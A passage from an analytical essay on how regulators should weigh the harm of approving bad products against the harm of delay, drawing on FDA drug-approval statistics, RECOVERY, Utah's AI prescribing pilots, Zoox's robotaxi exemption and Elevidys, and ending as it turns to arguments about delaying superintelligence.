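The FDA normally accepts a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass its trial, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), Vahid Montazerhodjat and the economist Andrew Lo, both then at MIT, estimated the false-positive rate that would minimise the expected harm to patients for 25 of the leading causes of early death in the United States.

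Montazerhodjat and Lo measured harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using American data from 2010. If the FDA approves a useless drug, the loss per patient is 0.07, the average severity of side effects from medical treatment. If it rejects an effective drug, the loss per patient is the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They then multiplied these losses by the number of people with the disease.

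The trial itself also does harm in their model. If the drug is useless, the patients who receive it suffer side effects without benefiting. If it is effective, each additional participant delays the drug for everybody.

Before the trial, they gave every drug a 50 percent chance of working. They then searched for the combination of trial size and pass mark that gave the lowest expected harm. Some of their results are below. The threshold probabilities come from putting their losses into the formula, with 0.07 as H and the severity of the disease as B:

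| Disease | Severity | Threshold probability | Patients per group | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 28% | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 37% | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 2,414 | 1.2% |

For pancreatic cancer, missing a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, so regulators should approve a drug once it has a 9 percent chance of working. In a trial of the best size, this means approving 27.9 percent of useless drugs. If half of the drugs tested work, about 22 percent of those approved would be useless.

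The paper first appeared as a working paper, which gave single figures. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The original pancreatic cancer figure of 27.9 percent is just above the later range, and people who cite it should use the range instead. Both versions reach the same conclusion.

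Critics of the FDA quickly took up the paper. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a column from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, praised it and called the FDA "far too conservative" in its subtitle. By the paper's figures, that is true for 20 of the 25 diseases. But 2.5 percent is too lax for the other five, which include diabetes, breast cancer and chronic lung disease and make up about three-quarters of the cases in the table.

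The results depend heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising it from 50 to 60 percent for pancreatic cancer would raise the best false-positive rate from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. At that rate a drug could pass even if the patients who took it did slightly worse than those on placebo. The last two rows of this table apply the paper's equations to lower starting chances:

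| Chance that the drug works, before the trial | Best false-positive rate for pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|
| 60% | 51.2% |
| 50% | 27.9% |
| 30% | about 11% |
| 10% | about 4% |

If only one in ten pancreatic cancer drugs that reach a final trial works, the FDA's usual standard is nearly right. Montazerhodjat and Lo themselves consider the 50 percent figure inefficient and suggest that the FDA use what it knows about each type of drug.

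The model also overstates the benefit of an effective drug. It counts the harm of rejecting one as the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured patients, although the drugs in the model have only a modest effect in the trial. If an effective drug removed a tenth of the harm from pancreatic cancer, B and H would be about equal, and the best rate would again be about 4 percent. Some omissions have the opposite effect. For example, trials of rare cancers recruit slowly, and including this in the model would increase the estimated harm of requiring more patients.

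The figure of 0.07 for the harm from a useless drug is also a rough average, and a harsh chemotherapy can do much more damage. The model leaves out the money spent on drugs that do nothing, so if a useless drug had no side effects, H would be zero and the formula would imply approving everything.

People who fear delay object that the model underestimates the harm of caution. According to a commentary republished with a Chinese translation on HeadSalon, Montazerhodjat and Lo take the supply of drugs as fixed, but larger trials cost more, so companies will develop fewer drugs. The criticism is fair, but a lax standard would also affect the supply. If more than a quarter of useless drugs could pass, companies would have more reason to test drugs they didn't expect to work, and a smaller share of tested drugs would work.

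The analysis gives good support for varying the standard of proof by disease, but much weaker support for any particular number. Anyone citing the 27.9 percent figure should always state the assumption that half of the drugs work.

### The FDA's Bayesian guidance and the choice of prior

Statistical methods that combine a prior with new data are called *Bayesian*. In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on them, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. Companies had already used such methods occasionally. For example, the main analysis of the final trial for Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022, drew on results from an earlier trial.

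Under the guidance, a trial can succeed if, given the prior and the data, the probability that the drug's effect exceeds some minimum is high enough. The company and the FDA have to settle both the minimum effect and the required probability in advance. The FDA describes three ways to do this:

- **Keep the old error rate.** The company sets the required probability so that a useless drug still has only a 2.5 percent chance of passing.
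- **Read the probability directly.** If the analysis gives a 98 percent chance that the drug works, the FDA decides whether a 2 percent chance that it doesn't is small enough.
- **Weigh the consequences.** The required probability depends on the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one, and can take into account how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

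Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed the third option. The threshold formula also helps in judging the second. Requiring a 98 percent chance of benefit minimises expected deaths only if the drug would do 49 times as much harm when it fails as good when it works. The FDA uses 98 percent only as an illustration, but a company or regulator that chose such a number should be able to explain why.

When a prior contains substantial outside information, the FDA no longer insists on controlling the false-positive rate. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026) call this "a major break from the past" in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. They accept the logic of the change, because the false-positive rate is calculated on the assumption that the drug does nothing, which earlier evidence may already contradict. But much more now depends on the prior.

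In the earlier example, a study reported a 40 percent reduction, and a sceptical prior left a 17 percent chance that the true reduction was at least 30 percent. A company might prefer an equally uncertain prior centred on 40 percent, perhaps because its own earlier trial had found that reduction. With that prior, the same study would leave an 83 percent chance. Either prior counts for as much as a second study of the same size.

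Under the draft, the company proposes the prior and the FDA reviews it. The company must list the evidence it used, the evidence it left out and why, and the steps it took to avoid selecting favourable studies. It must also show how the result would change under other reasonable priors. The FDA mentions sceptical priors as an option, for example when several similar drugs have failed, but says they haven't been standard practice. A company can also include an explicit term for bias, much like the allowance above. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, takes the main message to be that companies must justify their Bayesian designs, not just that they may use them.

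Some statisticians think that companies shouldn't choose the prior. Gelman's blog post quotes a critique by Scott Evans and three colleagues, who warn of a "loss of objectivity" if analyses use priors specific to the sponsor. One reader commented that letting the company choose the prior is a conflict of interest, and that the regulator's staff should tell the company which one to use. Gelman replied that companies already choose other parts of the analysis, such as the effect size used to plan the trial, and that letting them choose the prior is acceptable if they have to justify it. In *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, Więcek (2026) similarly sees the FDA's role as setting standards for evidence, not designing companies' trials.

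The epidemiologist Sander Greenland is less confident that review will be enough. He says in Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* that "weakly informative" has no standard definition, and that he has seen the term used in studies for a prior that pushed the result strongly in one direction. He also points out that the FDA has often made exceptions to its own guidelines. The agency told Undark that its review is "the main guardrail". John Scott, a senior FDA official, acknowledged that scientists can reasonably disagree about how to use earlier evidence, and that different divisions of the agency may reach different answers.

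*Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that two American drug industry groups, PhRMA and BIO, asked the FDA to limit the paperwork and to make clear that Bayesian methods aren't only for children's medicines and rare diseases. PhRMA has a point about priors that contain almost no outside information, since there is little in them to justify, but the argument doesn't extend to a prior that favours the company's drug.

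If officials chose the prior instead of companies, the choice still wouldn't be neutral, because officials have their own reasons to lean one way or the other. FDA decisions already involve informal judgements about earlier evidence, and Gelman and colleagues cite a survey of 912 applications in which the agency didn't explain that reasoning consistently. Outsiders can at least criticise a written prior. Greenland's remedy seems the most practical. It is a table that shows side by side what the prior implies alone, what the trial implies alone, and what they imply together. If the FDA also required the result under a standard sceptical prior, it would matter much less that the company had proposed its own.

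### Whether a death caused by approval should count for more

The threshold formula treats all deaths alike. Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and would want a regulator to give more weight to deaths from a harmful product than to deaths from delay. If each death caused by approval counts as much as w deaths allowed by delay, the condition for permitting becomes

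p > wH / (B + wH).

With a weight of 3, the threshold for the first drug in the example rises from 4.8 to 13 percent, and for the second from 75 to 90 percent. A regulator who uses this weight is willing to let almost three people die waiting to prevent one death from an approved product.

The best argument for a weight above 1 is that people have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped. Most of us think a surgeon may not kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five others. Another argument is that patients take a drug partly because they trust the government's approval, so if the drug kills them, the government has helped to put them in danger. The government has not misled someone in this way if they die of a disease while the FDA studies a treatment.

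On the other side, a regulator that refuses a drug does more than fail to help, because it stops a company from selling the drug to a dying patient who wants it. It is also unclear whether approval causes a death in the way the surgeon does, since the regulator only allows a company to sell the drug and a doctor to prescribe it. The distinction between intervening and withholding help can even depend on the legal default. Keeping a new drug off the market looks like withholding help, while ordering a driverless car off the road looks like intervening, yet both decisions stop people from using a product that might save them.

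The strongest argument for equal weights is based on what people would choose before they knew which mistake would affect them. Suppose that everyone has the same chance of getting a disease, and that one policy leads to 300 deaths from delay and another to 150 deaths from bad drugs. Everyone has a better chance of surviving under the second policy. A regulator who gave deaths from bad drugs a weight of 3 would choose the first, and it would be hard to explain to those people why the cause of death should matter more than their chance of dying.

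This argument works well when the same people face both risks, as patients with a particular disease often do. It is weaker when one group gets the benefit and another bears the risk, as with robotaxi passengers and the pedestrians around them. A weight close to 1 therefore seems right for a drug that informed patients can refuse, and a higher weight is easier to defend for products that endanger bystanders.

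People who can't agree on a weight can calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision:

w = pB / ((1 − p)H)

For the first drug, with a 30 percent chance of working, this is 300 / 35, or about 8.6. Anyone who counts a death from approval as less than eight times as bad as a death from delay should permit it. For the second drug the result is 0.14, so even someone who gives both kinds of death equal weight should refuse it.

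The same test can be applied to Montazerhodjat and Lo's model. By its equations, the usual 2.5 percent standard is right for pancreatic cancer only if harm from a useless drug counts about 20 times as much as harm from rejecting an effective one, which would be very hard to defend. But if only 10 percent of the drugs work, harm from a useless drug needs to count only about twice as much. Two people who disagree about whether the FDA is too cautious may therefore have much the same moral views but differ on how often new drugs work.

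## Choosing between refusing, permitting and permitting in stages

The threshold formula compares permitting a product permanently with refusing it permanently. Regulators usually have other options, such as waiting for a study, or permitting the product and withdrawing it if it turns out to be harmful. To choose between these options, they need to know how anyone would find out whether the product works, and whether they could still withdraw it afterwards.

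### What a year of evidence is worth

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning more before making it. Suppose a product has an 80 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 20 percent chance of causing 1,000 deaths a year. On average, permitting it saves 800 − 200 = 600 lives a year. The regulator is planning for the next ten years and would know for certain after one year of evidence whether the product works.

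| Policy | Expected lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Permit now, with no way to withdraw | 10 × 600 = 6,000 |
| Study for a year, then permit only if it works | 0.8 × 9 × 1,000 = 7,200 |
| Permit now, learn from use, withdraw after a year if harmful | 600 + 7,200 = 7,800 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then permit with no way to withdraw | 9 × 600 = 5,400 |

If the regulator can't withdraw the product later, it should wait. Waiting means saving 600 fewer lives in the first year, but it removes a 20 percent chance that a harmful product stays in use for nine more years. Removing that risk prevents 1,800 deaths on average, so waiting saves a net 1,200 lives on average, even though the product will probably work.

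That gain shrinks as the study gets longer. A study of two and a half years would save an expected 0.8 × 7.5 × 1,000 = 6,000 lives, the same as permitting the product at once, and any longer study would save fewer. A one-year study is also not worthwhile if the product is more than about 91 percent likely to work.

If the regulator can withdraw the product, and a year of use would reveal as much as a year of study, it should permit the product now. Doing so would also save the 600 lives in the first year.

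In the last row, the regulator waits but nobody runs a study, so it makes the same decision a year later and 600 fewer lives are saved. If only real use can reveal whether the product works, waiting a year before granting permission that the regulator can withdraw saves 600 + 0.8 × 8 × 1,000 = 7,000 lives, 800 fewer than starting now. Critics of delay are right to object in both cases. A regulator that asks for more evidence should be able to name the study that will provide it and say when the results are due.

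The 7,800 in the third row holds only if regulators always withdraw a harmful product on time. If there is more than a one-in-three chance that they would leave it on the market for the remaining nine years, the one-year study does better. Each extra year it takes to learn from use whether the product is harmful also loses 200 lives on average, so if learning this takes more than four years, the regulator should have done the one-year study first.

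Starting small can also make sense for a product that will probably fail. Suppose the chance of success is 40 percent. Permitting the product for good would lead to a net loss of lives on average, so a regulator using the threshold formula would refuse it. But a pilot covering a tenth of the people who would use it leads to an average net loss of only 20 lives in its first year. If the pilot shows whether the product works, the expected result is −20 + 0.4 × 9 × 1,000 = 3,580 lives saved, compared with none if the regulator refuses and nobody studies the product further.

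*Pilot Early, Commit Late*, by the investor Tewari (2026), compares the same three choices for a company deciding whether to adopt an AI system. It measures outcomes in money rather than lives, but two of its results are useful here. Greater uncertainty about future technology makes both waiting and piloting more valuable, because the company can still decline to go further. But a pilot is better than waiting only if its lessons apply to full use and are worth more than the pilot costs. A robotaxi pilot in Phoenix, for instance, provides little evidence about how safely the cars drive in snow.

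How easy it is to reverse a permission depends on the product. Doctors can stop prescribing a pill, and a company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers. But a company can't recall an AI model after publishing its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

### The RECOVERY trial

The dilemma is much smaller when a good study takes months instead of years. In March 2020, doctors had no proven treatment for COVID-19 and disagreed about several old drugs. Some gave patients dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, although the World Health Organization advised against routine steroid use. Many more gave hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug.

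Peter Horby and Martin Landray of the University of Oxford set up a trial called RECOVERY to test these drugs and others in British hospitals. They enrolled the first patient nine days after drafting the protocol. The design was simple enough for overworked hospital staff:

1. A doctor entered a few details about a patient on a website and ruled out any treatment that was unsuitable.
2. A computer randomly assigned the patient to usual care, or to usual care plus one of the drugs.
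3. Staff filled in one short form later, and the researchers used health service records to check who had died within 28 days.
4. An independent committee looked at the results as they came in, while the people running the trial couldn't see them.

Several drugs shared one usual-care group, which saved patients and time. Within three months the trial had enrolled more than 11,000 people. The organisers stopped enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine on 5 June and announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June. The final counts of deaths within 28 days were:

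| | With the drug | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 421 of 1,561 (27.0%) | 790 of 3,155 (25.0%) |
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) |
| – on a ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) |
| – on oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) |
| – on neither | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) |

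Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators. Patients who didn't need oxygen did slightly worse with it, though that could be chance. Giving the drug to everyone or to nobody would therefore have been a mistake. Hydroxychloroquine didn't reduce deaths, and the result was precise enough to rule out a useful benefit.

British hospitals could use dexamethasone for COVID-19 from the day of the announcement. NHS England later estimated that it had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide by March 2021. Those modelled totals are large compared with the about 120 deaths that would have been avoided in the trial if all 4,321 patients in the usual-care group had received the drug. The trial accounts for only some of those 120 deaths, because most of the patients wouldn't have received dexamethasone outside it either.

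The United States took a different approach to hydroxychloroquine. On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised its emergency use in hospital patients, without requiring a comparison group. Many thousands of Americans took it, but their doctors couldn't tell whether the drug had helped the survivors. The FDA withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, partly because of the RECOVERY result. The authorisation was quick and easy to reverse, but the evidence for reversing it came largely from patients who weren't treated under it.

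RECOVERY had advantages that few studies have. The drugs were already on sale for other diseases, one health service ran nearly all the hospitals, and a quarter of the patients died within a month. When deaths are that common, a trial needs about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 17 percent reduction. If one patient in 1,000 died, the trial would need about 500,000 in each group. A similar trial could quickly settle questions about treatments for sepsis or heart attacks, but would take far longer to show that an AI tool in an ordinary clinic prevents deaths.

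### What a staged permission needs

*Staged permission* starts small and widens, narrows or ends according to evidence collected along the way. Six parts make the difference between this and an ordinary approval with a promise attached:

| Part | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Limited exposure | A harmful product reaches many people before anyone notices |
| A comparison group | Nobody can separate the product's effect from what would have happened anyway |
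| Independent data | The seller decides what counts as a failure |
| Stopping rules fixed in advance | People find reasons to excuse a bad result |
| An expiry date | The permission continues even if the evidence never arrives |
| Someone able to enforce the terms | The company can ignore the other five |

The right size for the first stage depends on how small a risk of serious harm would matter. If 100 people use a product and none is seriously hurt, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 percent, because at that risk there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no serious injuries. After 500 people without a serious injury, that upper limit falls to 0.6 percent. A pilot can therefore be too small to justify the next stage, even if nobody is seriously hurt.

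A stopping rule needs a numerical limit. Suppose human drivers would have eight injury crashes over the distance a robotaxi fleet covers in a year. The regulator could announce beforehand that it will halt the fleet at 14. A fleet as safe as human drivers would reach 14 by chance about 3 percent of the time, while one twice as dangerous would reach it about 73 percent of the time. A lower limit would halt dangerous fleets more often, but also safe ones. People can agree on this trade-off more easily before they know whom the rule will hurt.

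Because of the expiry date, a company that wants to continue has to produce the evidence on time. Without an expiry date, the regulator would have to build a case against a product that people already use.

### Utah's AI prescribers

Utah has started to permit AI prescribing in stages. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, mostly for chronic conditions. Physicians were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. In October it also let an AI system from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit.

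According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every acne prescription the AI writes for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

The limits on exposure are sensible. Acne creams rarely do serious harm, although some are unsuitable during pregnancy. A first stage that can only rule out error rates above 3 percent is therefore easier to accept for these creams than for blood thinners. Patients renewing a prescription have at least taken the drug before, but the AI could miss a new illness or another drug that makes it dangerous.

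The comparison is weaker because the checks show whether a physician accepts the AI's prescription, not whether patients do as well as they would with ordinary care. Physicians who see the AI's answer first may also approve it too readily, especially after dozens of good ones. Utah could reduce this problem by asking some physicians to prescribe without seeing the AI's choice. To find out whether patients benefit, it could randomly assign some of them to an ordinary online appointment and compare both groups' skin and side effects after three months.

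Weekly samples are good for catching common errors but not rare ones. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and 1 percent contain a serious error, they have an 18 percent chance of seeing one in any given week and an 87 percent chance within ten weeks. If the rate is one in 1,000, they would see one about once a year on average. It would be better to supplement the random sample with cases that look risky, such as patients who report a side effect or come back with the same complaint.

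Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows. Utah should also make each step depend on the results, so that if there is a run of bad prescriptions among the first 100 patients, physicians keep approving every prescription. Who pays the physicians also matters, because a reviewer on the company's payroll has a reason to call an error minor. The state can end either pilot, and its waivers normally last a year before a company has to ask for an extension.

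The *cost of delay* argument is weak for acne, which hardly ever kills anyone. It is stronger for prescription renewals, because some people who run out of blood pressure tablets will have strokes. A pilot could measure part of the harm from delay by counting how many patients go without their medicine with and without the AI.

### Zoox's federal exemption

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA, the federal regulator, had earlier let Zoox demonstrate the vehicle but not charge for rides. It asked for comments on a commercial exemption in March 2026 and granted the exemption at the end of July, so the public part of the process took less than five months.

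The exemption covers parts of eight safety standards. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* lists the waived requirements, including those for windscreen wipers, mirrors, manual brake controls and sun visors. NHTSA concluded that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards.

That conclusion is not a finding about the car's driving, because the waived rules concern equipment, most of it meant for a human driver. There is no federal standard yet for how well an automated car must drive. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, said that Zoox's systems exceed the performance the waived rules require, but that the agency still had to satisfy itself about how the cars drive (Carrier Management, 2026). The staged part of the permission is supposed to let the agency check this.

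**Limited exposure.** Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years. This cap hardly restricts it now, since its whole fleet was 105 vehicles in July, when it recalled them because they might not detect heavy smoke. NHTSA sets tighter limits in its Operational Authorizations, which it can widen as the technology improves. According to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, the cars may not drive in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight, and trained remote staff must always be available. Within these limits, Zoox expanded to the Las Vegas airport in September (Fox Business, *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport*, 2026) and to the city's downtown in November (Focal News, *Zoox Robotaxis Roll Into Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District*, 2026).

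Each month Zoox has to report events such as lane departures, traffic citations and disengagements of the automated system. It also has to hand over video and police reports after crashes. NHTSA will therefore have much more data on Zoox's vehicles than on most cars. Outsiders will get maps of where the vehicles operate, but they also need mileage by city to compare Zoox's crash rate with that of human drivers. The reports come from the company, as Cruise's did, so somebody should check them against police and insurance records.

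If each of Zoox's 105 vehicles drove as far as a Waymo, the fleet would cover about 5 million miles a year. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 21 crashes serious enough to report to the police, so a year would be enough to show whether Zoox's crash rate is much lower. But human drivers would have only about 0.1 fatal crashes over the same distance. Even a fleet of 5,000, the most the exemption allows, would need more than a year to show an 80 percent reduction in fatal crashes.

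NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorization, and it can order every vehicle to stop if it finds an imminent danger. Few regulators have such a strong power. But NHTSA uses it at its own discretion, and no preset crash rate would automatically halt the service. Discretion helps the agency respond to problems nobody would have written into a rule, such as the smoke problem, but it also lets the agency keep excusing a mediocre record.

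NHTSA has reasons to want Zoox to succeed. It committed itself to the policy's success by announcing the exemption under the title *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Reason also worries that the first company with an exemption could shape the rules for its rivals, since NHTSA has said its oversight will evolve as Zoox's technology advances. A fixed crash limit for every company would help with both problems.

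Zoox's exemption ends on 31 July 2028, according to NHTSA's official notice (2026). But the agency is also rewriting the equipment standards that Zoox needed an exemption from, and expects that companies may then no longer need exemptions. If it finishes that work first, Zoox could certify its own vehicles and no longer be bound by the exemption's special conditions, whatever its crash record. New driving standards might replace those conditions, but the expert group that NHTSA is funding to help develop them has three years to do its work. Morrison aims to finalise the driving requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to a Bloomberg interview reprinted by Claims Journal. To avoid a gap, NHTSA could keep the reporting conditions in force until the driving standards exist.

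A company can also try to avoid the stages. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, reports that Tesla certified up to 1,000 of its own robotaxis without seeking the kind of exemption Zoox has. If that works, asking for permission will have brought Zoox closer oversight than Tesla faces.

| Part | Utah's acne pilot | Zoox's exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Limited exposure | Good: a short list of low-risk treatments | Good in practice, through limits on where and when the cars drive |
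| Comparison group | Weak: a physician's opinion of each prescription | Possible, if mileage by city becomes public |
| Independent data | Depends on who employs the reviewers | Partial: Zoox writes the reports, with video and police records after crashes |
| Stopping rules | Stages follow the number of patients | At NHTSA's discretion |
| Expiry date | Normally a year, with an extension possible | July 2028, but new standards could make it irrelevant |
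| Enforcement | The state can end the waiver | Strong powers, including a halt to the whole fleet |

Both pilots are better than a ban or unconditional approval, and both could produce much better evidence at little extra cost. But neither has a result, set in advance, that would make the regulator stop.

### How temporary permission becomes permanent

The FDA has permitted drugs in stages since 1992 through *accelerated approval*. The program has done a lot of good. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 additional years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each. It also reports Merck's view that the program brought pembrolizumab to patients about three years sooner. But the program has also shown how the second stage can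 fail.

Confirmatory trials often run late. In 2022, federal inspectors found that, of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials, 35 had trials past their original completion dates. A company already selling a drug gains little by finishing a trial that might end its sales. Sarepta won accelerated approval for two Duchenne muscular dystrophy drugs, in 2019 and 2021. Results from the confirmatory trial for both drugs came out in November 2025, almost six years after the first approval, and the trial missed its main goal.

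Congress gave the FDA more power over these trials in late 2022. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies have to report progress every 180 days instead of every year. The FDA has since said that a trial is under way only if it has started enrolling patients and has a realistic completion date. Requiring enrollment to start before the drug goes on sale is probably the most useful of these changes, since it avoids asking people to risk a placebo when they could buy the drug.

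The FDA can also withdraw drugs faster than before. The old procedure could take years, as it did for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. The FDA approved Makena in early 2011, and a large trial found in 2019 that it didn't work. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the company contested this and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. In the ten-year example, delays as long as Makena's, eight years for the evidence and another four for the withdrawal, would keep the product on sale for all ten years even if it were harmful. Permitting it early would then save 6,000 lives on average, fewer than the 7,200 saved by doing a one-year study first.

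Prompt evidence and stronger powers help only if somebody is willing to use them. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other experts about what predicts success in accelerated approval. They considered a large effect on the *surrogate endpoint* a good sign. They considered it a bad sign when a company turned to accelerated approval as a "salvage option" after failing to get the evidence for full approval.

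### Elevidys

Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys fits that description. Boys with Duchenne can't make dystrophin, a protein that protects their muscles, and most of them lose the ability to walk by their early teens. Elevidys uses a virus to deliver a gene for microdystrophin, a shortened version of that protein. Patients receive it once, at a price of $3.2 million.

In an early randomised trial of 41 boys, those who received Elevidys made the protein but didn't move significantly better than those on placebo. Sarepta then asked for accelerated approval, with microdystrophin as the surrogate. Its history since then is:

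| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The FDA grants accelerated approval for boys aged 4 and 5 who can walk |
| October 2023 | The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, misses its main goal |
| June 2024 | The FDA grants regular approval for patients aged 4 and over who can walk, and accelerated approval for those who can't |
| March and June 2025 | Sarepta reports that two teenage boys who couldn't walk have died of liver failure |
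| July 2025 | The FDA asks Sarepta to stop all shipments, then lets it resume for patients who can walk |
| November 2025 | The FDA removes the approval for patients who can't walk and adds its most serious type of warning |

The EMBARK trial had enrolled its patients before the first approval, and its results came out only four months after it. On a 34-point scale of movement, the 63 boys who received Elevidys improved by 2.6 points in a year and the 62 on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

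Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled his own reviewers and widened the approval. He had an argument for doing so, since treated boys did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they could stand up from the floor. A year may also be too short to see the full benefit in young boys, many of whom are still improving as they grow. Because Duchenne is fatal and lost muscle doesn't come back, even a modest chance of a benefit might justify treatment.

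That argument is reasonable for boys like those in the trial. The decision about patients who couldn't walk is much harder to defend. For them the FDA relied on microdystrophin again, after a trial in which boys had made the protein without a clear improvement in the main outcome. These patients were also older and heavier, so they generally received more of the virus, and both boys who died of liver failure were in this group. A surrogate should get a product through the first stage only. If the confirmatory trial fails to show that the surrogate predicts a benefit, the regulator shouldn't use it again to give more patients access.

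People often miscount the deaths. The third person whose death led to the FDA's request in July 2025 was a 51-year-old man in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same type of virus as Elevidys. The FDA also investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys, and concluded that the treatment hadn't caused it.

By then roughly 900 people had received Elevidys. If two deaths in 900 reflect the true risk, there would be an 87 percent chance of no such death in a trial that gave the drug to 63 boys. A larger or longer trial might have revealed the danger earlier, but so might a slower expansion in which doctors treated and closely monitored the first few dozen patients who couldn't walk before treating anyone else in that group.

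Withdrawing the product was difficult even then. Sarepta at first refused the FDA's request to stop shipping, then gave in three days later. Shipments for patients who could walk resumed after about a week, during the campaign against Prasad. Parents had good reason to be angry, since their sons were losing strength every month and had no comparable alternative. For the same reason, a regulator that approves a drug for desperate patients should expect difficulty withdrawing it. In the ten-year example, permitting the product early was worthwhile only if regulators would withdraw a harmful one at least two-thirds of the time.

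The treatment is irreversible. The virus stays in the body's tissues, and the patient usually develops antibodies that rule out another gene therapy of the same kind. A boy who receives a weak treatment now may therefore lose his chance of a better one in five years. That loss belongs in H, the harm from a mistaken approval, although it doesn't appear in any count of side effects.

It has also become harder to find out how well Elevidys works. The boys on placebo in EMBARK received Elevidys after a year, so the trial can't compare treated and untreated boys beyond that point. Sarepta has since reported that treated boys are doing better after three years than similar untreated boys from other studies. That is encouraging, but families who join a gene therapy trial may differ from others in the care their sons get, and Sarepta has a financial interest in the result because it sells the drug.

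Elevidys is still on sale in the United States for patients aged four and over who can walk. The FDA has required Sarepta to follow about 200 of them for at least a year to learn more about liver damage, but this study can't show whether the treatment works. European regulators recommended against approving it in July 2025. Sales of Elevidys have been falling, and Sarepta appointed a new chief executive this July (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

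Other companies want to use the same surrogate. In the opinion column *FDA Should Demand Proof, Not Just Protein, for Duchenne*, Lee (2026) argues that the FDA should first insist on evidence that microdystrophin predicts a real benefit. Pfizer's experience supports this. Its gene therapy also led boys to make a shortened dystrophin, but it failed to improve their movement in a final trial in 2024, and Pfizer gave it up. If the FDA does approve another of these therapies early, it could write two restrictions into the approval in case the confirmatory trial misses its main goal. No new patients would receive the therapy outside a trial, and its use would not be expanded to other groups until a second trial succeeded.

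## The argument that slowing advanced AI costs lives every day

Nobody could withdraw an AI system that had killed everyone, whereas a regulator who approves a harmful gene therapy can at least stop its sale. Yet some of the largest claims about the harm done by delay concern *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Its supporters hope it would cure nearly all diseases and even stop ageing.

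Marc Andreessen put the argument bluntly in his 2023 manifesto. In a passage that TechRadar quotes, he wrote that AI can fix causes of death "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire", and that letting people die by preventing such AI from existing is "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI could end.

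Andreessen's claim about "any deceleration" covers both a rule that delays mammography software and a pause on superintelligence. His examples could all come from specialised systems, which such a pause might not affect.

Bostrom (2026) makes a much more careful case for superintelligence itself in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He starts from the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it they will die fairly soon, and if it works they gain many healthy years.

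The figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only the baseline. If superintelligence had a 10 percent chance of being able to prevent these deaths, and it reached half the people concerned, the expected loss from delay would be 8,500 lives a day, before subtracting anyone the technology might kill.

### The 97 percent figure

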